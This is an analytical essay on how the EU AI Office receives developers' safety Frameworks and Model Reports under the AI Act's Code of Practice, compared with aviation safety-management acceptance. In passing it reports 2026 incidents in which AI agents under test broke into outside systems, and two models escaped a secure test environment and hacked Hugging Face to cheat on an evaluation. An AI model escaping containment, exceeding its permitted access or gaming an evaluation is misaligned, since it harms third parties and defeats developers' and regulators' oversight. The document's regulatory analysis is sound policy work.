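OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model by assessing its "residual risk", the risk that remains after safeguards. The company combines test results with other evidence in a "holistic judgment", and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk it considers too high. xAI (2026) likewise requires its own evaluations before releasing its models to the public. An announcement by either company that a model's risks are acceptable is not evidence that the AI Office agrees.

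An airline that starts flying to a mountain airport must also judge whether its crew training and weather limits reduce the risk enough. When the authority accepts the airline's SMS, it assesses whether the airline has a sound way of making such judgements, but the AI Office does not have to assess this for a Framework.

The Code's glossary also uses "accepted" for the views of the industry, defining a best practice as one "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. A developer can therefore follow a best practice without any authority having accepted it. The Commission formally accepts or rejects a provider's arguments about classification, but that decision determines whether the provider has the extra duties, not whether its Framework is adequate.

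### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the developer applies its Framework to a particular model. To address the risk of cyber attack, for example, it would give the model's results on the relevant tests, place the model in one of the Framework's tiers and explain why its safeguards are sufficient.

The Code requires much more detail in the Model Report than in the Framework. The developer must give a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let AI Office staff check, for example, whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed. The AI Office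 can ask for more samples.

The report must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators and security reviewers that the Code requires, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If no outside evaluator helped test the model, the developer must explain why the Code's exceptions applied. The developer must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

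The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact the report only where national security laws require it. The AI Office may therefore receive the detailed evidence only on the day of release, although it should already have the Framework.

The Code lets a signatory submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must then send an interim report without delay. This report must justify accepting the risks and explain how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the evaluation results. The AI Office could therefore have the developer's conclusion for about three weeks without most of the evidence for it. The Code does not specify how the office should assess good faith or how it should inform the signatory of its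 view.

### An example from notification to release

A developer has signed the Code but has never had a model with systemic risk. On Monday 1 March 2027, it settles the training plan for a new model and calculates that training will pass the threshold. It aims to release the model in the EU on 14 June.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | Latest permitted date | Must the AI Office or Commission reply? |
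|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Notifies the Commission of the model | 15 March, two weeks after learning that the model will pass the threshold | Only if the developer contests the classification |
| 5 April | Confirms its Framework | 5 April, four weeks after notification | No |
| 12 April | Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework | 12 April, five business days after confirmation | No |
| 11 June | Finds the model's risks acceptable | Before release | No |
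| 14 June | Gives the AI Office the Model Report and releases the model | The report is due by the time of release | No |

The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office at any of these points. The only formal reply it could receive is the Commission's decision if it challenges the classification, and the FAQ does not require the developer to hold back release while it waits for that decision.

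In this example, the four-week limit comes before 31 May, the deadline set by the requirement to confirm the Framework two weeks before release. If a developer notified the Commission only three weeks before a planned release, the two-week requirement would come first, and the developer would have one week to confirm its Framework.

By release day, the AI Office has had the Framework for nine weeks and may have had the Model Report for only a few minutes. It could have used those weeks to study the Framework and ask questions, but not to check whether the developer applied the Framework's criteria properly to the finished model, because the developer made its finding about the model only on 11 June.

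If the developer qualified for the extra 15 business days, it could release the model on 14 June with an interim report and deliver the full one by 5 July. The model would already be in use when the office first saw the evaluation results.

The developer can still miss its release date. If its own assessment on 11 June shows that the risks are too high, the Code requires it to hold back or restrict the model until it has dealt with them. The AI Office could also use its enforcement powers to intervene, but if it takes no action, the release goes ahead.

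### Updates after release

After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model under Measure 1.2. It might collect reports from users, offer rewards for finding flaws or watch public forums for signs of misuse. It must also generally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

If the developer learns something that seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable, it must update the Model Report within a reasonable time. A serious incident could weaken the case, and so could a better testing method that reveals new abilities. When the developer changes the model in a way that requires an update, such as by giving it new tools, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It has five business days after confirming the update to give the AI Office access to the report, so users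 could have the new version before the office has the report.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated Model Report at least every six months. The developer in the example would have to provide one by 14 December 2027. It would be exempt if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and conditions of use had not changed, if it were going to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counted as similarly safe or safer. In its public summary, OpenAI describes the first exemption more loosely, saying it will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption does not include the word "materially".

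Under Measure 1.3, the signatory must assess the Framework itself every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. In the example, the first assessment is due by 14 June 2028. A near miss in March 2028 that cast doubt on the safeguards would require an earlier one.

The assessment must cover whether the Framework suits the company's models now and over the next 12 months. It must also record any times the company did not follow the Framework, and why. If the company might fail to follow it again, it must make a plan to correct the problem. The company then updates the Framework as appropriate, without undue delay, and adds a version number, a date and a changelog entry.

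OpenAI commits to publishing a log of material changes within 30 days of an update, but the AI Office should receive the updated Framework within five business days of its confirmation. Measure 1.4 does not require signatories to submit the annual assessment. If a developer discovered during the assessment that it had skipped a required test but saw no need to change its Framework, it would have to send the AI Office the assessment only if the office asked for it.

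## What receipt means in law and what the AI Office has done since

In the June 2027 example, the developer gives the AI Office its Framework on 12 April and releases its model on 14 June. If the AI Office doesn't respond in between, the developer may still release the model, but it has no more reason to think its Framework adequate than it had in April. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a period after which silence counts as acceptance. An aviation authority can accept a revised SMS manual by not objecting in time, but only where its rules provide for this.

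Sending the document still helps the developer, because it fulfils one of the commitments the developer made when it signed the Code. How much it helps depends on how far EU law lets a signatory rely on the Code.

### The Code, the signature and the Framework

In 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member States, found the Code adequate. They assessed the Code's text, not the companies that follow it. Under the version of Article 56(6) then in force, reproduced by the EU AI Act website, they had to judge whether the Code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. If the AI Office had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules for providers instead, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 56*.

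The European Union amended Article 56(6) in July 2026. The Commission now makes the assessment, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board must also regularly evaluate how far participants achieve the Code's objectives, but the amended text does not require a verdict on each participant.

A company that signs the Code commits to following it. It can sign before it has a Framework, and a company whose models pose no systemic risk can sign the whole Code without being required to have one. The Commission's list of signatories therefore does not show how many of them have a Framework or whether those Frameworks are good.

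Judging a particular Framework would mean deciding, for example, whether its risk tiers are measurable and whether its planned safeguards would be strong enough. The AI Office has a general duty to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether signatories adhere to the Code. It has no duty to reach a conclusion about any one Framework, and no deadline for doing so.

The finding that the Code is adequate resembles EASA's publication of an acceptable means of compliance. Airlines that use EASA's method and signatories to the Code both know that their method is good enough. But an aviation authority checks whether an airline has applied the method properly before issuing a certificate, while a signatory can release a model before anyone outside the company has checked how it applied the Code.

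### What a signatory can rely on

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised European standard is available. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a company adheres to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the company does what the Code requires. It would not normally ask the company to justify from first principles why its methods satisfy the Act. The Commission also says that signatories will benefit from increased trust.

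If the Commission fines a signatory, it may treat commitments that the company has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor. The guidelines do not specify how large the reduction might be. Because they refer to implemented commitments, a signature alone should not reduce a fine.

A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. For example, xAI can rely on the Code for its safety duties but has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

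The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission says they reflect its interpretation of the Act and will guide its enforcement. In them, the Commission describes how it intends to treat signatories in general and does not promise to find any particular signatory compliant. The Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards exist.

The Code may also change. The European Commission has said that the AI Office will review it at least every two years, so a Framework that closely followed the 2025 text may need revision even if the company's models stay the same.

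### Whether silence protects a signatory later

Suppose a signatory sends the AI Office its Framework in September 2025. The Framework's highest tier for cyber attack describes a model so capable that the signatory would probably never have to apply the strictest safeguards. The AI Office does not comment. In 2027 an official reads the Framework closely and concludes that the tiers do not meet the Code's requirements.

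The company could not reply that the AI Office had accepted the tiers in 2025. EU courts protect expectations that an authority has created by giving precise assurances, and silence from an office with no duty to reply is hard to describe as one. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and require changes, and it could use that power in 2027 even though it had not objected before.

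The AI Office's long silence might help the company in a smaller way. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and the company could argue that it was not negligent to keep using tiers that the AI Office had had on file for two years without objecting. The Commission might reply that the company itself had the duty to write an adequate Framework. The company's argument would be stronger if officials had discussed the tiers with it and raised no concerns.

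Other people can also prompt the AI Office to re-examine a provider. A company that builds products on a provider's model can lodge a reasoned complaint that the provider has infringed the Act. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, so an employee could report that a company ignores its own Framework.

Under EU law, companies get clearer answers about some AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Under the July 2026 amendment, if the AI Office investigates such a system and finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, it must close the case with a decision. The amendment also makes the office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before they go on the market, which it must entrust to specialised assessment bodies. Neither provision covers the duties behind a Framework, which concern the underlying model.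 EU lawmakers were evidently willing to have the office oversee checks before release in some cases, but they did not require such checks for Frameworks.

### Developers that have not signed

Under the last part of Article 55(2), a provider of a model with systemic risk that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This applies to Meta if its models have systemic risk.

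Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to formally approve a code and give it general validity in the EU. "Approved" now presumably means "assessed as adequate", the phrase the Commission's guidelines use throughout.

According to the guidelines, a provider outside the Code must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests comparing these measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. For instance, a developer that does not use risk tiers could describe how it decides when a model needs stronger safeguards and why this works at least as well. The Code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it may still end up explaining its methods by reference to it.

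The provider may also receive more requests later for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. The Commission says it will typically need more detailed information from such providers, including about changes they make to a model during its life.

The wording of Article 55(2) is closer to an acceptance procedure than anything in the Code. The provider must justify its own measures, and the Act names the Commission to assess them. For a signatory, the Commission has assessed the Code, and the Act does not require a separate assessment of the signatory's Framework.

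The procedure in Article 55(2) lacks most of what makes acceptance useful to an airline. The article sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require the Commission to tell the provider the result. It does not require the provider to wait for the result before releasing a model, and it gives a favourable result no particular effect. Article 52 is more definite, because the Commission accepts or rejects the provider's arguments about whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk group.

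A certified European airline must wait for approval before it uses an alternative to EASA's published methods, whereas a declared operator only has to notify its authority. A developer that has not signed the Code is in much the same position as the declared operator, except that under the Act the Commission is expected to assess its measures at some point. If the Commission told such a developer that its measures were adequate, the developer would have an official opinion on its own arrangements, which signatories do not routinely receive.

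### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, within weeks of receiving its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

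Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

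The Commission did not name the recipients. A spokesman said the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Many of the safety questions cover subjects that a signatory should already have addressed in its Framework or Model Reports. The published accounts do not show why the AI Office asked them. It may have found the documents too vague, it may have wanted to know what the companies do in practice, or it may have been asking companies that had not yet sent any documents.

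If a company did not receive a request, that does not necessarily mean the AI Office was satisfied with its Framework. Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them in the preceding months. A company may therefore have been left out because it had already answered the same questions informally.

Companies are legally required to provide the requested information. Euractiv explains that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to answer. This is a change from the first year, when a developer could decline to discuss its Framework without risking a penalty. But a request is only a way to get information, and the AI Office can send one even to a company whose Framework is excellent.

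### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Commission officials were in talks with both companies by the end of that month, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

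This is the closest thing to a published judgement on a signatory's safety documents, but it falls well short of one. The claim comes from one news outlet, and the accounts do not identify the documents as Frameworks. "Insufficient" could mean that the documents left out facts about the incidents. A company can have a sound process for managing risk and still send a regulator an incomplete account of what went wrong.

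The Commission asked for more in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The last is the closest to a question about a Framework. If the incidents cast doubt on a company's Framework, a good answer might include a revised version and the reasons for each change.

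It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exempts internal testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

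The answer will affect how much of a Framework the AI Office can enforce. If the exemption covers everything a company does with an unreleased model, the Commission may find it hard to penalise a signatory for skipping the tests that its Framework requires during development.

Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

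As of 6 December 2026, the AI Office had published no verdict on any company's Framework and no assessment of a non-signatory's alternative means of compliance. It may have given companies its views in private, but other developers cannot learn from those views and the public cannot check them.

In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as evaluation results.

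### Five arrangements compared

Aviation authorities also rely on declarations, but they generally receive much less material to judge with them than the AI Office does. A charter company's declaration to the FAA does not include its SMS procedures, whereas the AI Office receives the whole Framework and a detailed report on each model. However, the AI Office has less of a duty to respond than an aviation authority that receives a declaration.

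The table describes the usual case for each arrangement. The row on FAA acceptance covers the large airlines already flying when the 2015 rule took effect.

| Arrangement | Is a reply due? | Must the activity wait? | What does the authority check first? | What does the outcome protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU certification | Yes, a certificate once the applicant has corrected all deficiencies | Yes | The design of the SMS, the manuals, the managers and the premises, with demonstration flights | The right to operate, unless the authority later limits, suspends or revokes the certificate |
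| EU operator declaration | Yes, an acknowledgement of receipt | Generally no, once the operator has declared | Whether the declaration is complete and shows any sign of non-compliance | The operator has met its duty to declare, but has no finding that its SMS is adequate |
| FAA acceptance before 2024 | Yes, on the implementation plan and then on the SMS | No, but the airline had to meet deadlines for both | The plan, then the SMS against the requirements of Part 5 | The airline had a finding that its SMS was acceptable, but remained subject to surveillance |
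| FAA declaration | An acknowledgement, which is expressly not an acceptance | No, for companies that already hold a certificate or authorisation | Nothing in the SMS itself until later surveillance | The company has met its duty to declare, but has no finding that its SMS complies |
| AI Office receipt | No | No | Nothing that the Code requires the office to check | The signatory has met its commitment to submit the Framework, but has no finding that it is adequate |

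## Whether acceptance finds weak systems and whether AI frameworks need it

Formal acceptance would give a signatory an official finding that its Framework is adequate, which it now lacks. That finding would be worth little if authorities often accepted weak systems. Auditors and accident investigators in the United States and Canada have described serious weaknesses in several SMSs, even though an authority had accepted the system or was regularly inspecting the company.

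### Southwest Airlines

In 2018 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, began an audit of the FAA's oversight of Southwest Airlines. The audit followed a hotline complaint and an engine failure that killed a passenger, the first such death in the United States in more than nine years. *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) reports the results.

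Senior FAA managers told the auditors that the local office was not prepared to oversee Southwest's SMS when the agency accepted it. The FAA had rushed implementation and training to meet the deadlines in its rule. Inspectors also had no guidance on how to evaluate the risk assessments that airlines use to decide which hazards need controls.

The consequences appeared later, when inspectors approved major changes to Southwest's pilot training without asking for a risk assessment. They did not learn that the airline had not done one. In February 2019, both wings of a Southwest aircraft struck the runway during an attempted landing in strong, gusting winds. The FAA investigated and suggested that the airline consider including gusts in its wind limits. The agency did not know that Southwest's risk assessment had concluded that factors such as gusts and wind shear were not hazards.

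The SMS also made it easier for the FAA to tolerate problems it knew about. The agency knew from January 2018 that Southwest was giving pilots inaccurate figures for their aircraft's weight and balance, which affect handling on take-off and landing. Between March 2018 and July 2019, Southwest's figures contained more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds, the largest nearly 7,000 pounds. Southwest submitted an analysis concluding that errors below 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA never accepted this as a definition of "accurate", but it used 1,500 pounds as a reporting threshold and let the flights continue.

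Southwest had also bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines, and people acting on the FAA's behalf had approved 71 of them on the day the airline submitted them. By October 2019 Southwest had fully inspected 39 of the 88 and found undocumented, non-conforming or unverifiable repairs on 24. The FAA allowed the rest to keep flying while the inspections went on. The auditors concluded that in both cases the agency had used the airline's risk assessments to justify continued violations of other safety rules, which the SMS rule does not permit.

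The FAA agreed with all 11 of the auditors' recommendations, including one to write guidance on evaluating risk assessments. Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with what it called unsubstantiated references to its safety culture. The evidence on culture is mostly opinion from interviews, in which 28 of 46 FAA oversight staff raised concerns. The missing risk assessment for pilot training is harder to dispute, and an inspector could have discovered that it was missing by asking for one document.

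### Boeing

In 2020 the FAA accepted the SMS of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, which was not yet required to have one. Congress later had a panel of experts review the company's safety management. The panel's findings are in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024.

The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected both ICAO's and the FAA's requirements. An authority that compared the documents with the rules would therefore have found little wrong. But many employees could not explain what the SMS was for. Boeing counted how many people completed SMS training but did not measure what they learned. Employees doubted that the official reporting system would keep them anonymous, so they preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. Those reports did not consistently reach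 the SMS.

To establish this, the panel spent about a year on its review, read more than 4,000 pages of documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at six sites. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, found that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), workers had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it again without the bolts. The work wasn't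 inspected because nobody had created the required record of the removal.

The FAA official who advised Boeing on its SMS told investigators that the agency accepted it because Boeing had established the necessary processes and procedures, and that the FAA had seen the company carry them out. But the NTSB says the system began operating in June 2021, so the FAA apparently accepted it before it was fully in use.

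After that, the agency did no SMS-specific surveillance because no rule yet required Boeing to have an SMS. Most of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not attended SMS training. The NTSB also interviewed 15 people from the 737 production line, including managers and contractors, and none could explain what an SMS was.

A more thorough acceptance might still not have prevented the accident. In June 2023, three months before its workers left out the bolts, Boeing started a safety risk assessment of how they removed parts, because problems kept recurring. The assessment was still unfinished when the accident happened. The FAA also knew about the problem, since Boeing's instruction for removing parts had come up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. Boeing had revised that instruction 11 times in ten years, until it was more than 50 pages long.

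The NTSB concluded that the accident's probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately, and that the FAA's poor enforcement and audit planning contributed. Boeing's SMS had identified a hazard and the FAA had evidence of it, but neither Boeing nor the FAA corrected it in time.

### Two Canadian airlines

The Canadian cases are better evidence about surveillance than about acceptance, because it is unclear what Transport Canada had formally accepted at either airline. In August 2013 an overloaded Buffalo Airways DC-3 had an engine fire just after take-off from Yellowknife and came down beside a runway, without injury to any of the 24 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2015) found that the airline did not have an effective SMS.

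Transport Canada had inspected the airline without noticing its unsafe practices in calculating weight and take-off performance, according to findings by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network. The Board's *TSB Recommendation A16-14* explains that the unsafe conditions went unidentified while surveillance focused on the airline's processes. An inspector who checks only the loading procedure can miss an overloaded aircraft. The Board wanted "a balanced approach" (quoted in Werfelman, 2015) that would combine audits of safety management with ordinary compliance inspections.

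Transport Canada found problems at West Wind Aviation but did not get the airline to fix them effectively. In December 2017, one of the airline's aircraft took off from Fond-du-Lac, a remote airport in Saskatchewan, with ice on its wings and tail. It hit the ground 17 seconds later, and one passenger died of their injuries. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A17C0146*, West Wind had begun flying to Fond-du-Lac in 2014 with no effective controls for ice that forms on aircraft while they are on the ground. Taking off from remote airports with some ice on the aircraft had become common practice at the company.

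A formal finding that an SMS is inadequate is useful only if the authority then makes the company correct it. Transport Canada found several concerns with West Wind's SMS in 2010 and 2013, yet it reduced its detailed inspections to one every four years, according to Wings Magazine. In 2016 it found "systemic failures" and chose enhanced monitoring. The Board judged the resulting oversight ineffective.

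These problems extended beyond two airlines. After a 2012 audit, Canada's Auditor General told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that Transport Canada had an appropriate regulatory framework and method but that many of its inspections had weaknesses. Transport Canada later made inspections of particular processes its main form of planned oversight and examined whole systems only when something prompted it to. In 2020 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada warned that checking compliance in part of an organisation does not show that the organisation can manage its risks. The Board's 2016 recommendation for better oversight was still open in March 2026.

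### What the record leaves out

Investigators learn about an SMS when something has gone wrong, so their reports are a poor guide to how often acceptance works. If EASA prevents an accident by making a new airline rewrite its hazard procedures before certification, nobody writes a report about it. In 2008, Canadian auditors did find some evidence of such corrections in files where inspectors had identified deficiencies and made companies fix them, but nobody can tell which fixes prevented an accident.

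It is also hard to measure whether requiring an SMS reduces accidents. In its 2024 rule, the FAA estimated that developing and running the new SMSs would cost 47.4 million dollars a year, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards that companies find. If each death prevented is valued at 10 million dollars, the requirement would have to prevent about five deaths a year to cover that cost. The FAA described the benefits but did not quantify them, so it did not establish whether the rule would prevent that many.

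It is hard to get a firm answer from accident counts. The FAA reviewed 248 accidents from a five-year period and identified 39 serious ones that an SMS might have mitigated. If SMSs prevented half of those, the total of 248 would fall by about 20, but a total of that size commonly varies by about 16 in either direction by chance. A study of these operators would need many more years of data, or would have to count less serious events that happen more often. It would also have to separate the effect of the SMS from the effects of changes in aircraft, training and traffic over the same period.

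Canada has had SMS rules for longer, but the Flight Safety Foundation reports that witnesses before the parliamentary committee that reviewed aviation safety disagreed sharply about the merits of SMSs. Kathleen Fox, then chair of the Transportation Safety Board, said SMSs could help any commercial operator "when properly implemented". The committee wanted SMSs to be accompanied by well-funded oversight and enough trained inspectors. The industry association ATAC credits SMSs with "a huge benefit" to aviation safety in Canada, but this is an assertion by the companies' own representatives.

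ICAO's audits do not settle the question either. Canada was among the ten best performers in 2005, the year its first SMS rules took effect, but scored only 65.1 percent in 2023. Transport Canada's *Deputy Minister's appearance at the Committee of the Whole* (2025) notes that the score measures the regulatory system, not safety directly. ATAC denies that Canada's decision to adopt SMSs caused the decline.

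The aviation record therefore suggests that acceptance can establish whether a company has the required procedures, and that a trained inspector can judge whether they are suitable. To find out whether people use them, the authority has to come back later, talk to staff and check their work against the documents.

### The case for accepting Frameworks

Civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to verify what developers report. A formal acceptance step would go further, because the AI Office would have to reach a conclusion about each Framework and report it to the developer.

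One advantage of formal acceptance is that the AI Office would have a deadline for responding to developers. At present, an official may read a Framework in its first week or its second year, and the developer cannot tell which. Canadian airlines received replies to their project plans within 90 days. But a deadline can also lead a regulator to accept a system before its inspectors are ready to judge it, as happened when the FAA accepted Southwest's SMS on time. A deadline would improve the AI Office's decisions only if the office had enough trained staff to meet it and could refuse a Framework it had not had time to understand.

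Acceptance before release could also stop some weak documents. The public summary of OpenAI's Framework gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them. An official deciding whether to accept the full version would have to check it for the same gap, and OpenAI would have to fill or defend any gap before releasing its next model. The office can ask about this now, but it doesn't have to.

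The same official would have more trouble noticing that employees ignored a complete Framework. Boeing's procedures matched the rules, and it took hundreds of interviews to discover how little many employees knew about them. Reviewing the document is still useful because it can reveal serious flaws in the Framework itself. If a company's highest tier describes an ability so extreme that no model will reach it, the strictest safeguards will never apply, even if employees follow the Framework.

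When the check happens also matters. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. This happened during testing, so a check shortly before release would have come too late. To cover such risks, the AI Office would need to accept a developer's Framework before the developer ran its more dangerous tests.

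The argument for acceptance most likely to appeal to developers is that it would give them legal certainty. Legal certainty also appealed to the American aviation associations that wanted operators to be able to consult the FAA before oversight began. A developer cannot be sure what terms such as "state-of-the-art" in the Code require. If the AI Office accepted its Framework, the developer would know that its tiers were good enough on that date.

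The certainty would not last indefinitely. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* describes the company's earlier system as an "FAA-accepted voluntary SMS", but Boeing still had to give the FAA a plan for moving to the compulsory version. An accepted Framework could similarly become inadequate when a model gained new abilities or the Code changed. The developer would have some protection against penalties for past conduct but would still have to keep the Framework up to date.

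### The case against

The signatories acknowledge in the Code that the best methods for ensuring safety are still evolving. An official who rejected a Framework in 2027 might be enforcing a method that researchers would abandon in 2028. Developers might also copy whatever the office had accepted first, even if a better method were available.

Aviation authorities face a milder version of this problem, which they handle by accepting a process rather than a particular technique. An inspector can ask whether an airline has a sound way to identify hazards without prescribing the method. The AI Office could likewise ask whether a developer's tiers are measurable, whether its safeguards correspond to the tiers and who can stop a release. These questions do not depend on which test for hacking ability is best this year. But the office would still have to answer the hardest question, which is whether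 the level of risk the developer chose is low enough.

Delay is another objection. AI developers release models and change safeguards often, and they could complain about waiting for approval each time, as Pinnacle Airlines did before the FAA's 2015 rule. Waiting could also harm safety if a developer had to delay an improved safeguard until an official had read about it.

The FAA's answer to Pinnacle, acceptance instead of approval, would also work for AI Frameworks. A Framework covers the whole company and should change less often than the company's models. The AI Office could accept it once, require notice of later changes and let urgent safeguards take effect immediately. This would avoid a wait before each release, but a company with an accepted Framework could then release a model with a poor risk assessment.

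Another concern is that people will treat a regulator's acceptance as proof of safety. The best evidence for this is the Southwest audit, a case in which the FAA itself relied too heavily on the airline's SMS. Customers and journalists know less than the FAA and could more easily misunderstand a statement that the AI Office had "accepted" a company's Framework. A senator made a related point about Boeing in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's records, calling for effective safety management systems "not in name" but in reality.

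An authority can reduce this risk by stating exactly what it has examined. The FAA, for example, tells charter companies that its acknowledgment of a declaration is not acceptance. The AI Office could publish a short decision confirming that it had reviewed the design of a Framework but had not tested any model or checked whether employees followed the procedures, although some people would still read only the word "accepted".

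Staffing is the most practical objection. The AI Office unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. The FAA had 23 safety inspectors and 11 engineers managing Boeing's certificates when the aircraft with the missing bolts was in production, and the NTSB still found the agency's oversight ineffective. The AI Office's unit is about as large as the FAA's team for that one manufacturer, but it has to deal with every developer of the most capable models.

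If only 5 to 15 providers have the extra duties, as the chairs of the Code's safety chapter assumed, the unit has at least two people per provider. Reading 15 Frameworks is manageable, but checking whether 15 companies follow them would take far more time, and the same unit also has to deal with Model Reports, incidents and enforcement. If the computing threshold eventually covers many more models, as some estimates suggest, even reading the Frameworks could become difficult.

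These arguments do not rule out acceptance, but they suggest that hurried acceptance would be worse than receiving Frameworks without implying approval. If the office accepted every Framework because it lacked the time to refuse any, it would reassure developers about their legal position and give the public false confidence. It would also make later enforcement harder, since a developer could cite the acceptance in its defence.

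### Options between receipt and acceptance

Aviation authorities use several procedures that require less work than full acceptance. The AI Office could introduce weaker forms of each without new legislation. Making all developers wait before releasing a model, or giving the office's silence a legal effect, would probably require amending the AI Act, which now lets providers release models without permission.

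| Option | Possible under the present Act | Likely to need an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check with an acknowledgement | The AI Office adopts it as its normal practice | A legal duty to reply, or a ban on release before the reply |
| Non-objection within a fixed period | The office promises comments by a certain date, and a revised Code has signatories submit earlier | Silence that counts as acceptance, or a waiting period for all providers |
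| Signed declaration | A revised Code asks signatories for one | A declaration from every provider, including those outside the Code |
| Approval of a staged plan | A signatory and the office agree on dates | A duty on every provider to obtain approval of its plan |

A completeness check would be the easiest to introduce. European aviation authorities already do this for operators that submit declarations. An AI Office official could similarly check a Framework for measurable tiers, safeguards for each tier, a forecast of when models will reach the next tier, and the people responsible, then reply with a list of anything missing.

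Such a check would probably have caught a missing set of tiers, but it would have passed Boeing's SMS documents. Its main benefit would be to show that someone had looked at the Framework. The office would need to word its reply carefully, as the FAA does, so that a company could not present an acknowledgement as approval.

Under a non-objection procedure, the AI Office would have, say, 30 days to object to a Framework. Signatories would have to submit earlier than the Code now requires, because the office may receive a Framework only a week before release. An overworked office might also let the 30 days pass without reading the Framework, which is the weakness of acceptance by silence in aviation. Requiring the office to record who reviewed the Framework and what that person examined would make a failure to read it harder to hide.

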